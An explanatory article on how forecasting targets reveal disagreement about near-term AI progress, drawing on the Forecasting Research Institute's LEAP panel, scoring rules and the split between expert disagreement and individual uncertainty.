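# Disagreement about near-term AI progress, and how forecasting targets reveal it

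## What a forecasting target is and who makes the forecasts

A forecasting target is a precisely stated future outcome, with a date and a way of checking it, for which people give probabilities or numbers. Researchers now collect such forecasts about artificial intelligence because people often disagree about its progress even when they describe it in the same words. Suppose two people both say progress will be "fast", and each is then asked for the probability that, by the end of 2027, some AI system will complete four out of five software tasks that would each take a skilled programmer a full working day. One answers 80% and the other 10%. An employer who trusted the first would plan hiring quite differently from one who trusted the second. Forecasts from real experts can differ by nearly as much.

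### One target taken apart

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and runs forecasting surveys, asked a panel of AI experts how well AI would do on a mathematics test called FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints the target in full, which shows how much has to be specified before a numerical forecast has a clear meaning.

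FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of hundreds of unpublished problems, most of which would take an expert mathematician hours or days to solve. A system has less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, sorts the problems into tiers. Tier 1 problems are at hard undergraduate or olympiad level, Tier 3 problems are for a specialist in the relevant field, and Tier 4 problems, added later, are meant to take experts weeks or months.

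FRI's target is the highest percentage of Tier 1–3 problems that any AI model has solved, not counting Tier 4. Because the best score so far cannot fall, FRI raised any forecast below 19%, the best result as of April 2025, to 19%. A target about the average model, or the best freely available one, would have had different answers.

The three dates, January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031, are in effect three separate targets. A person can expect little progress by the first and a great deal by the last.

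Then comes the source that decides. Epoch AI reports the scores and a member of FRI's staff confirms them. Much of the remaining text deals with what happens if that fails. If Epoch changes the problems themselves, FRI will pay for a test on the original April 2025 set. If nobody has reported a score in the year before the date, perhaps because the best systems already exceed 90% and the benchmark no longer separates them, FRI will decide with at least three outside experts in AI evaluation. And if a model has trained on the test problems, FRI may adjust or disqualify its score. Forecasters call the final decision on how a target turned out its resolution, and they want the rules for it fixed in advance, since people who have already lost an argument tend to discover ambiguities. (Good wording is a craft of its own.)

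The last part is the form of the answer. For FrontierMath, each panelist gave three numbers per date, called quantile forecasts, which the panelist thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. For example, someone who writes 40, 60 and 80 sees a 25% chance of a score under 40%, a 50% chance of a score under 60%, and a 75% chance of a score under 80%. The middle number is that person's central forecast, and the distance between the outer two indicates how unsure they are. A single probability is enough for an event that either happens or does not. For instance, FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous questions in mathematics. For a few targets, FRI asks only for a single best estimate.

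Another common measure in AI forecasting is the time horizon, published by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. An 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours means that the model succeeds at about four in five tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, though the model may finish much sooner. The same model has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast two targets based on this measure: the year in which a model would first reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026.

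For some outcomes that people care about, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), no organization like Epoch or METR publishes a measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The target resolves as "yes" if more than half of the panelists agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so forecasters have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. Murphy and colleagues prefer to resolve targets from outside data. Where none exist, they plan to ask panelists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value.

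### Turning an answer into a score

After a question resolves, each forecast can be scored. The most common rule for probabilities is the Brier score, which FRI also uses. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the programming outcome from the opening example happens, the person who said 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the person who said 10% scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

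The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event occurs, and the 10% forecast scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. If the event does not occur, the scores are calculated from the 20% and 90% probabilities that the two people gave to its not happening.

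| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

The Brier and log scores differ mainly at extreme probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, and a forecast of 1% gets 0.98, which is not much worse. The log scores for the same two forecasts are −2.30 and −4.61, and a forecast of exactly 0% gets minus infinity. An organiser who chooses the log score therefore treats false certainty as a very serious error.

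Both rules are proper, which means that people get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Let p be the probability that a forecaster really holds and q the one she reports. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot change the second term on the right. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25, which is worse. The log score also favors the honest report, with an expected score of −0.61 compared with −0.76 for the bolder one.

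Without the squaring, the rule would lose this property. If an organiser penalised forecasters by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same person, believing 70%, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Everyone with a mild opinion would do best to report an extreme one, and the results would show far more disagreement than exists.

Quantile forecasts need their own scoring rule, and FRI uses one whose penalties depend on the direction of the error. For the 25% quantile, a forecast ten points too high receives a penalty of 7.5, while one ten points too low receives 2.5. The weights are three to one because a person's honest 25% value should prove too high one time in four and too low three times in four. The two risks therefore balance at that value, and moving the forecast either way increases the expected penalty. The weights swap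 at the 75% quantile and are equal at the median.

Proper scores encourage honest forecasts only if payment depends on the score. Many earlier surveys of AI experts paid people for taking part, regardless of their answers. FRI pays for participation (experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000) and adds prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues concede that if a few top performers win large prizes, forecasters can have an incentive to gamble on an extreme forecast, even when the underlying score is proper.

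### Who makes the forecasts

Comparisons of AI forecasts usually involve researchers, economists, policy specialists, people at AI companies, superforecasters and the general public. Only the superforecasters have a membership list, which Good Judgment Inc. maintains. For the other groups, someone has to decide whom to invite, so the reported view of economists, for example, depends partly on which economists were chosen.

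AI researchers have the longest record as forecasters. For most earlier expert surveys, organisers contacted people who had published papers at leading machine-learning and computer-science conferences. FRI invites researchers with top-rated papers at major conferences and highly cited authors, whom it selects within age bands so that older authors do not crowd out younger ones. Its economists are well-cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of US economic experts, and attendees of economics conferences on AI. For policy specialists, it listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picked research staff from each at random.

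Company staff and company leaders need to be treated separately. FRI finds staff through their contributions to leading models or their jobs at AI firms that have raised a lot of money. Of its 76 industry respondents, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues took leaders' views from public statements, such as essays and interviews, in which the leaders may also have been addressing investors, regulators or recruits. These statements rarely include a resolution rule or quantiles, so any comparison between leaders and a panel is between loose claims and precise ones.

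A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions such as elections and conflicts. Most of those on FRI's panel finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Whether that accuracy carries over to AI has to be tested on the targets themselves. AI systems now compete with skilled human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters from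 the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

To survey the general public, researchers use standing survey panels or online polling platforms. FRI started with about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, then specifically recruited Republicans over 50 and people without a college degree, because few of either had replied at first. After weighting, the sample matches the US population on age, income, education, party and a few other traits, but its members are probably still more diligent than the public as a whole.

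### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

These groups all take part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the survey that the FrontierMath target comes from. FRI launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it in numbered waves for at least three years. The first three waves included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The 339 experts include everyone who finished at least one wave, so any single result is based on fewer people. Expert completions fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third.

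Each wave has five or six questions on topics such as investment, electricity use, benchmark scores, adoption at work and harm to society. The plan was for roughly one wave a month, but the pace has been a little slower, and the eighth ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a ninth. FRI plans to repeat some questions every year to follow the same people's views over time.

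Panelists see background information and, where it exists, a historical baseline before they answer. They write down their reasons, and FRI awards prizes for the best explanations. The median time spent on a survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public. Over three waves, the panel wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, which help to show whether two people with different forecasts disagree about the technology, about how quickly firms will adopt it, or about what the question meant. FRI has also turned some written answers into forecasting targets. In the first wave, it asked an open-ended question about the main cognitive limitations of AI, and in the second it had panelists forecast how many of their colleagues would still consider each limitation serious by the end of 2030.

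People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from those who ignore it. Among LEAP's expert respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories were under-represented, making up 8% of respondents compared with 18% of invitees. FRI therefore weights the expert answers so that the sample resembles the original list of invitees on these and several other traits, and gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. Murphy and colleagues report that this hardly changes their aggregate results. That is only partly reassuring, because weights can correct only for traits that FRI recorded. If the laboratory employees who answered hold different views from those who did not, weighting by employer will not reveal the difference.

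## How far experts disagree with one another

For most targets, LEAP's experts collectively consider a wide range of outcomes possible. This range combines within-forecaster uncertainty, the spread of outcomes that one person considers possible, and between-forecaster disagreement, the spread of different people's central forecasts. Anyone who relies on the panel needs to know how much each contributes. If the experts are all unsure in much the same way, asking another expert will not narrow the range. But if each is fairly confident and they contradict one another, some are much closer to the truth than others, and it is worth finding out which.

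### Splitting the spread

When two people forecast the same benchmark score, an analyst can combine their forecasts by averaging their probability distributions, so that each possible score gets the mean of the two probabilities. This pooled distribution gives the same odds as picking one of the two people at random and then drawing a score from that person's distribution.

The usual measure of its width is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

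total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The proof is short. Let M be the mean of the pooled distribution, m one forecaster's own mean, and x an outcome drawn from her distribution. Then

(x − M)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − M) + (m − M)².

When we average over the outcomes she considers possible, the first term on the right becomes her own variance, and the middle term becomes zero because x − m averages to zero. The last term is the squared distance between her mean and the panel's. Averaging over all the forecasters gives the law.

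Two invented panels show why the split matters.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual means | 20 and 60 | 35 and 45 |
| Standard deviation of each person's forecast | 10 | about 21.8 |
| Average of the individual variances | 100 | 475 |
| Variance of the individual means | 400 | 25 |
| Total variance | 500 | 500 |
| Pooled mean and standard deviation | 40 and about 22.4 | 40 and about 22.4 |
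| Share of variance from disagreement | 80% | 5% |

The pooled mean and standard deviation don't distinguish the two panels, even though the members of panel A hold incompatible views, while those of panel B hold nearly the same view and are both very unsure of it. If all four forecasters had bell-shaped distributions in mind and the score turned out to be 25, that result would have been about 400 times as likely under the lower forecast in panel A as under the higher one. In panel B it would have been only 1.4 times as likely, so it would give almost no evidence about which forecaster had better judgment.

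The percentage can mislead on its own. If both members of panel A became more confident and cut their standard deviations from 10 to 5, the share from disagreement would rise from 80% to 94%, although neither had changed their central forecast. An organiser tracking disagreement over the years should record the variance of the means as well as its share of the total.

### From three numbers to a whole distribution

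The law of total variance requires a mean and a variance for each person, but LEAP panelists give only three quantiles. Murphy and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each panelist's answers, minimizing the squared differences between the curve's quantiles and those answers. They use a beta distribution for outcomes with a floor and a ceiling, such as a percentage, and a gamma distribution, which has a long tail on the open side, for outcomes with only one limit, such as annual investment. They then average the fitted curves, using LEAP's usual weights, and apply the law to the average.

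Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the outer two quantiles, and the panelist has not said how far out it goes. Two experts might both write 100, 200 and 400 for investment in billions of dollars, though one thinks anything above 600 is nearly impossible and the other sees a one-in-ten chance of 2,000. Their fitted curves would be identical. Because variance depends on squared distances, remote outcomes count heavily, and a wrong guess about them can noticeably change the uncertainty figure. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

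Curves of these two kinds also have at most one peak between their limits, so they fit badly when an expert expects AI either to stall near its present level or to advance far beyond it, with little chance of anything in between. The method also uses experts' ranges without adjusting them. If experts habitually give ranges that are too narrow, the calculation will understate uncertainty and overstate the share that comes from disagreement.

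Partly for these reasons, Murphy and colleagues also report two rougher measures that need no fitted curve. For disagreement, they give the range that contains the middle half of the experts' central forecasts. For uncertainty, they give the range from the median of the experts' 25% quantiles to the median of their 75% quantiles. The ends of this second range may come from different experts, so it is not a confidence interval, but it indicates how wide a typical expert's range is.

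A pooled distribution describes what a group believes but is not necessarily the group's best forecast. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters produces a miscalibrated forecast.

### About half of the spread is disagreement

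In the first three waves, across all questions where forecasters could express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. The panel is therefore some way from both of the invented ones. Its members have real differences, and most also admit that they could be very wrong.

Three forecasting targets, in their original units, show how far experts disagree. One is the share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI methods available only since 2022.

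| Target | Median central forecast | Middle half of central forecasts | Typical expert's own range, 25% to 75% | Share of variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% | 9% to 28% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% | 8% to 35% | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved drugs that AI helped discover, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 43% | 52% |

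In each row, the values in the third and fourth columns are similar. The gap between a fairly cautious expert and a fairly bold one is about as wide as the gap between the low and high outcomes that a typical expert considers plausible. This supports the roughly even split without relying on beta or gamma curves.

Experts are less sure about later dates, but disagreement does not always account for a larger share of the variance. For work hours, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution grows from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, and the share of the variance due to disagreement rises from 35% to 47%. These figures imply that the spread of the experts' means widens from about 3 points to about 15. For drugs, disagreement made up 59% of the variance for 2027 and 2030, but 52% for 2040.

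Some of the sharpest disagreements are about whether an event will happen. Each expert gives a single probability for these targets, so there is no individual range to compare with the differences between experts. A quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040, and another quarter gave one below 30%. The odds implied by those two figures differ by a factor of ten. The top tenth of experts put the chance at 95% or more and the bottom tenth at 15% or less, a spread that the median of 60% does not show. Even for the end of 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

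The drug target divides the panel almost as sharply. The top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected a tenth or less. An investor in drug discovery who followed one group would build a different company from one who followed the other. On white-collar employment, the experts disagreed even about the direction. The median expert expected the number of US jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, but the middle half of forecasts ran from a fall of 4% to a rise of 5%. (The target covers all causes of job growth and loss, so some of this disagreement may have nothing to do with AI.)

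Experts disagreed on a similar scale in a survey outside LEAP. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* discusses a survey that asked experts when it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Like LEAP's variance figures, these percentages are interpolated, since no expert was asked specifically about 2048 or 2103.

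None of these measures can detect an error that all the experts share. If every expert's forecast were 20 points too low, the disagreement and uncertainty would be the same as if the forecasts were right on average. A shared error is a realistic possibility, because Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

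### Profession explains little of it

LEAP's four professional groups rarely differed significantly in their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues tested the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and people who work at AI companies are enthusiastic, which would make much of the disagreement a disagreement between professions. They compared the groups two at a time, giving six pairs, on each of 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. About 20 would be expected to do so by chance if the professions did not differ at all.

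The dozen extra results are weak evidence of a real gap. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, with several dates and quantiles for each, and the same people answered many of the questions. One unusual group of economists could therefore produce several significant results at once. But the groups are small, so the tests could easily miss a moderate difference. Any gaps between professions are probably small compared with the gaps between individuals.

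By the law of total variance, the variance of the experts' central forecasts equals the average variance within professions plus the variance of the professions' averages. Suppose economists' forecasts for some target average 16%, computer scientists' average 20%, and the standard deviation within each group is 15 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, the variance between professions is 4 and the variance within them is 225, so profession would explain less than 2% of the variance in their forecasts.

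So an organiser who invites two people from each field may not hear the full range of opinion. A panel of only economists might well include most of it. Murphy and colleagues do not yet know which characteristics do predict an expert's forecast, and plan to study this as the survey continues.

### What fast and slow forecasters rely on

The experts' written explanations, which averaged 92 words per forecast, are the best evidence of why they disagree. Murphy and colleagues summarise the common arguments but don't measure how much each one affects the forecasts. People can also choose a number by instinct and justify it afterwards. The explanations therefore indicate where the experts disagree, but they can't provide an itemised breakdown of the 51%.

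Experts often draw opposite conclusions from the same history. FRI described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. FRI asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Their average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. One expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". A third thought the past three years had been "qualitatively immense" and that highly autonomous systems could follow.

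On FrontierMath, fast and slow forecasters both assumed that scores would follow an S-curve. Benchmark scores tend to do this, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. One fast forecaster argued that gains would accelerate as scores rose from the 19% baseline towards 50%. Slow forecasters believed the steep part was already over. Which of them is right depends on the ceiling, the highest score current methods can reach. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the speed of improvement is proportional to the current score times the distance left to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, progress at 50% is about 1.6 times as fast as at 19%. If the ceiling is 30%, progress is fastest at 15%, and a model at 19% has already passed that point. The early data fit both views fairly well, so more of the same data would not have settled the argument in 2025.

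Forecasters disagreed about the ceiling because they disagreed about the technology. Fast forecasters pointed to the gains from letting a model spend more computation on each problem, then a fairly new technique. They thought steady improvement on existing language models would be enough, especially with specialised tools for checking proofs. Many slow forecasters doubted that any amount of extra computation would overcome the limits of the models' design. On the Millennium Prize Problems, one mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques and get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. In this view, high scores on olympiad problems are poor evidence, because known methods can solve those problems in an afternoon. Fast forecasters replied that mathematics is unusually well suited to machine learning because a computer can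 check a proof. Another slow forecaster objected that training a model beyond expert level requires problems with a reliable way to reward success, and that no one had yet built such problems for research at that level.

A larger disagreement concerns feedback. Many fast forecasters expected AI to speed up AI research, so that each generation of systems would help to build a better one sooner. Slow forecasters pointed to inputs that software cannot easily replace, such as electricity, computing hardware and good training data. When the first LEAP waves ran, this was mostly an argument about the future, but there is now some evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was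 going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic redacted the most important data on commercial grounds, and a sceptic of runaway acceleration objected that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most worried about such acceleration, agreed that the debate needs much more and much better evidence. A doubling of speed is also compatible with both positions, because it doesn't show whether the speed will keep rising, as it would in a feedback loop.

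Other experts were sceptical about what happens after the research is done, so their forecasts for adoption and economic impact could stay low even if they expected capable models. One of them argued that a bottleneck becomes more important as everything around it speeds up, just as a blockage of the Suez Canal does more economic damage when world shipping has grown. For example, if a ten-month project consists of eight months of work that AI can do ten times faster and two months of waiting for permits, AI shortens it to 2.8 months. Waiting then takes up more than two thirds of the project instead of a fifth, and even an infinitely fast AI could not get the project below two months.

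The details of the bottleneck depend on the target. For drugs, slow forecasters cited a median of more than ten years for US approval, and noted that AI-discovered compounds had done well in the first phase of clinical trials but no better than usual in the second. Fast forecasters thought that AI could shorten the trials, partly by simulating how a drug acts in the body. For driverless cars, slow forecasters said that each city needs its own adjustments, down to single intersections, so success in Phoenix does not transfer easily to New York. Fast forecasters noted that Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, was more than doubling every year, and expected the data from each new city to make the next one easier.

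Experts also differed over whom to believe. High forecasters on the Millennium Prize target most often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Most low forecasters did not mention the remark, and some of those who did attributed it to corporate interest. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Low forecasters also started from the historical record: mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. Most high forecasters did not mention this record or thought that AI had made it irrelevant.

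Some of the gap also came from how forecasters interpreted the question. Those who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speedup of human work as "substantial assistance." Low forecasters read the phrase more strictly, and one pointed to the requirement that people would probably not have produced AI's contribution without it. Two experts with identical views about mathematics and AI could therefore give quite different probabilities. An analysis using the law of total variance would treat all of that difference as disagreement about the future.

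People can also agree on a forecast while disagreeing about nearly everything behind it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists forecast the value of leading AI companies, their hiring and the construction of data centres at the end of 2025. Some explained high valuations and rapid construction as a bubble. Others expected AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to greatly raise companies' revenues without more staff. Both explanations support high near-term forecasts but imply opposite forecasts for later, so the variance of the near-term forecasts alone would not reveal the disagreement.

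### Later waves

The highlights published for waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 (wave 10 ended in July 2026) do not update the split between disagreement and uncertainty, but they contain some indirect evidence that the differences among experts have lasted. For wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that panelists "still substantially disagreed with each other" about a benchmark of hard programming problems.

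The eighth wave, in the spring of 2026, repeated a question from the first about the impact of AI by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of a "technological Richter scale", on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. About nine months after their first answer, 74% of participants were within one point of it, 15% had moved up by more than that and 11% had moved down by more. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the average expert who answered both times had moved up by only 0.2 points. If most people hardly move, and the rest move in both directions, the original disagreement is likely to survive. But one point is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so an expert could change their mind considerably and still be within a point of their first answer. The experts who answered both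 times also converged somewhat, as the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

For the AGI target in the same wave, assuming that it resolves as "yes", the median expert gave a 25% chance that the panel would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The typical expert's middle 50% range is therefore 26 years wide, and that doesn't account for differences between experts.

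In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public, and the institute reports that forecasters drew opposite conclusions from this. Those who expected early restrictions took it to mean that dangerous capabilities had arrived and governments would soon have to act, while those who expected late ones took it to mean that companies were restraining themselves, which left governments with less reason to step in. On the risk of a global catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress increases the danger by leaving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of the world's population.

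Several questions in the ninth and tenth waves asked for conditional forecasts, in which panelists assumed in turn that AI progress up to 2030 had been slow or rapid. This removes much of the disagreement about how fast the technology will advance, but panelists still gave opposing reasons for their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that many doubted AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several others thought AI could reduce the poverty itself. Panelists also forecast how much money the average American chatbot user would require to go without AI for a month. That average is dominated by a small number of heavy users who would require very large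 sums. Panelists with high forecasts expected this group to grow, while those with low forecasts expected casual newcomers to pull the average down.

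## How experts, skilled forecasters, company leaders and the public differ

Economists and AI engineers on the LEAP panel gave much the same forecasts, so an expert's profession doesn't predict their views well. Experts differ more from other groups. In the first waves, they expected faster progress than the public on most targets. Some leaders of AI companies have named dates about two decades earlier than the median expert's. Superforecasters usually expected slightly slower progress than the experts did. But the gaps vary a lot by target, and some reverse.

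### Experts and the public

The median expert forecast that AI would solve 75% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. Murphy and colleagues also found that 23% of the experts and 6% of the public gave a central forecast of 90% or more for FrontierMath.

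With about 1,400 members of the public on the panel, even a modest difference is statistically significant. To describe how much the two groups overlap, Murphy and colleagues use a statistic called Cliff's delta (δ). It compares every expert with every member of the public:

δ = share of pairs in which the expert forecasts more progress − share of pairs in which the member of the public does

Suppose three experts forecast 10, 20 and 30, and three members of the public forecast 5, 10 and 25. Across the nine possible pairs of one expert and one member of the public, the expert's forecast is higher in six, lower in two and tied in one, so δ = 6/9 − 2/9 = 0.44.

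Across the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues also used to compare professions, δ was 0.16. They describe this as an expert being "16% more likely" to predict faster progress than chance would suggest, which is easy to misread. If there are no ties, a δ of 0.16 means that the expert expects faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. For work hours, δ was 0.29, or roughly 64% against 36%. A pair counts the same whether the two forecasts are one point apart or fifty, so δ can't replace the medians. Murphy and colleagues also calculated δ without the weights that make the public sample resemble the US population.

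The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts, and significantly more in 21%. The public's forecasts of the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs were sometimes higher than the experts' and sometimes lower. In the table, a positive δ means the experts gave higher forecasts than the public.

| Sales in | δ for the 25% quantile | δ for the median | δ for the 75% quantile |
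|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| 2030 | −0.14 | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| 2040 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The median member of the public expected the share to rise sixfold, from 2.5% in 2027 to 15% in 2040, while the median expert expected it to rise almost sixteenfold, from 1.6% to 25%. The values of δ also increase from left to right in every row, because experts tended to give wider ranges. The public looks more optimistic than experts about AI in medicine if we compare only the 25% quantiles for 2030, but less optimistic if we compare only the medians for 2040.

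The public also gave slightly higher forecasts for the "rapid" scenario for 2030, averaging 26% compared with the experts' 23%. Because forecasters were predicting the panel's choices, this gap could come from different guesses about how panelists will vote rather than different expectations about AI progress. A forecaster might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, or because she is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected that it had treated the answers as probabilities.

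### Superforecasters

In the first waves, superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts in 26% of the 68 forecasts and significantly more in 4%. By this count they were much closer to the experts than the public was, but there were only 60 superforecasters, and a small group needs a larger gap to reach significance. Their δ against the experts was 0.098, so the expert predicted faster progress in about 55% of expert–superforecaster pairs, compared with 58% of pairs of an expert and a member of the public. Similarly, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, a small group of experts was more optimistic about AI progress than about 80 superforecasters.

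The gap was much wider on some individual targets. The medians below come from Murphy and colleagues for the first three waves, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's reports for waves 4, 8 and 9.

| Target | LEAP wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 1–3 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved drugs that AI helped discover, 2040 | 1–3 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
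| Worldwide capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 4 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are worth $10 billion each | 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 8 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI reaches 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 8 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 | 9 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

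Superforecasters expected less from driverless cars than even the public did, but far more from AI-discovered drugs than the experts did. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, they also expected more progress than the experts did on software tasks. Extrapolating recorded trends might explain their software forecasts, because METR's regular measurements make it easy, but it doesn't explain their low forecasts for driverless cars, since the number of driverless trips had also been growing very fast.

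The median expert's forecasts for the two software targets in that wave imply that progress will slow after 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which would take 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or about seven months per doubling. The median expert did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours until the end of 2030, which would mean another 1.23 doublings in four years, or 39 months per doubling.

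| Group | Implied doubling time, April to December 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7 months | 20 months |
| Experts | 7 months | 39 months |
| Public | 8 months | 93 months |

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* reports that METR found the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and every four months in 2024–25. All three groups' medians therefore imply that progress will follow the seven-month trend to the end of 2026 and then slow sharply, and the groups differ mainly in the size of that slowdown.

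This calculation would be sound for a single consistent forecaster, because the date by which she sees a 50% chance of reaching eight hours is also the date at which her median horizon reaches eight hours. But the group medians on two questions can come from different people, and some panelists may have answered the second question without thinking about the first. An organiser could easily show forecasters the doubling time their answers imply and ask whether they meant it.

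On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and not far below the other two medians.

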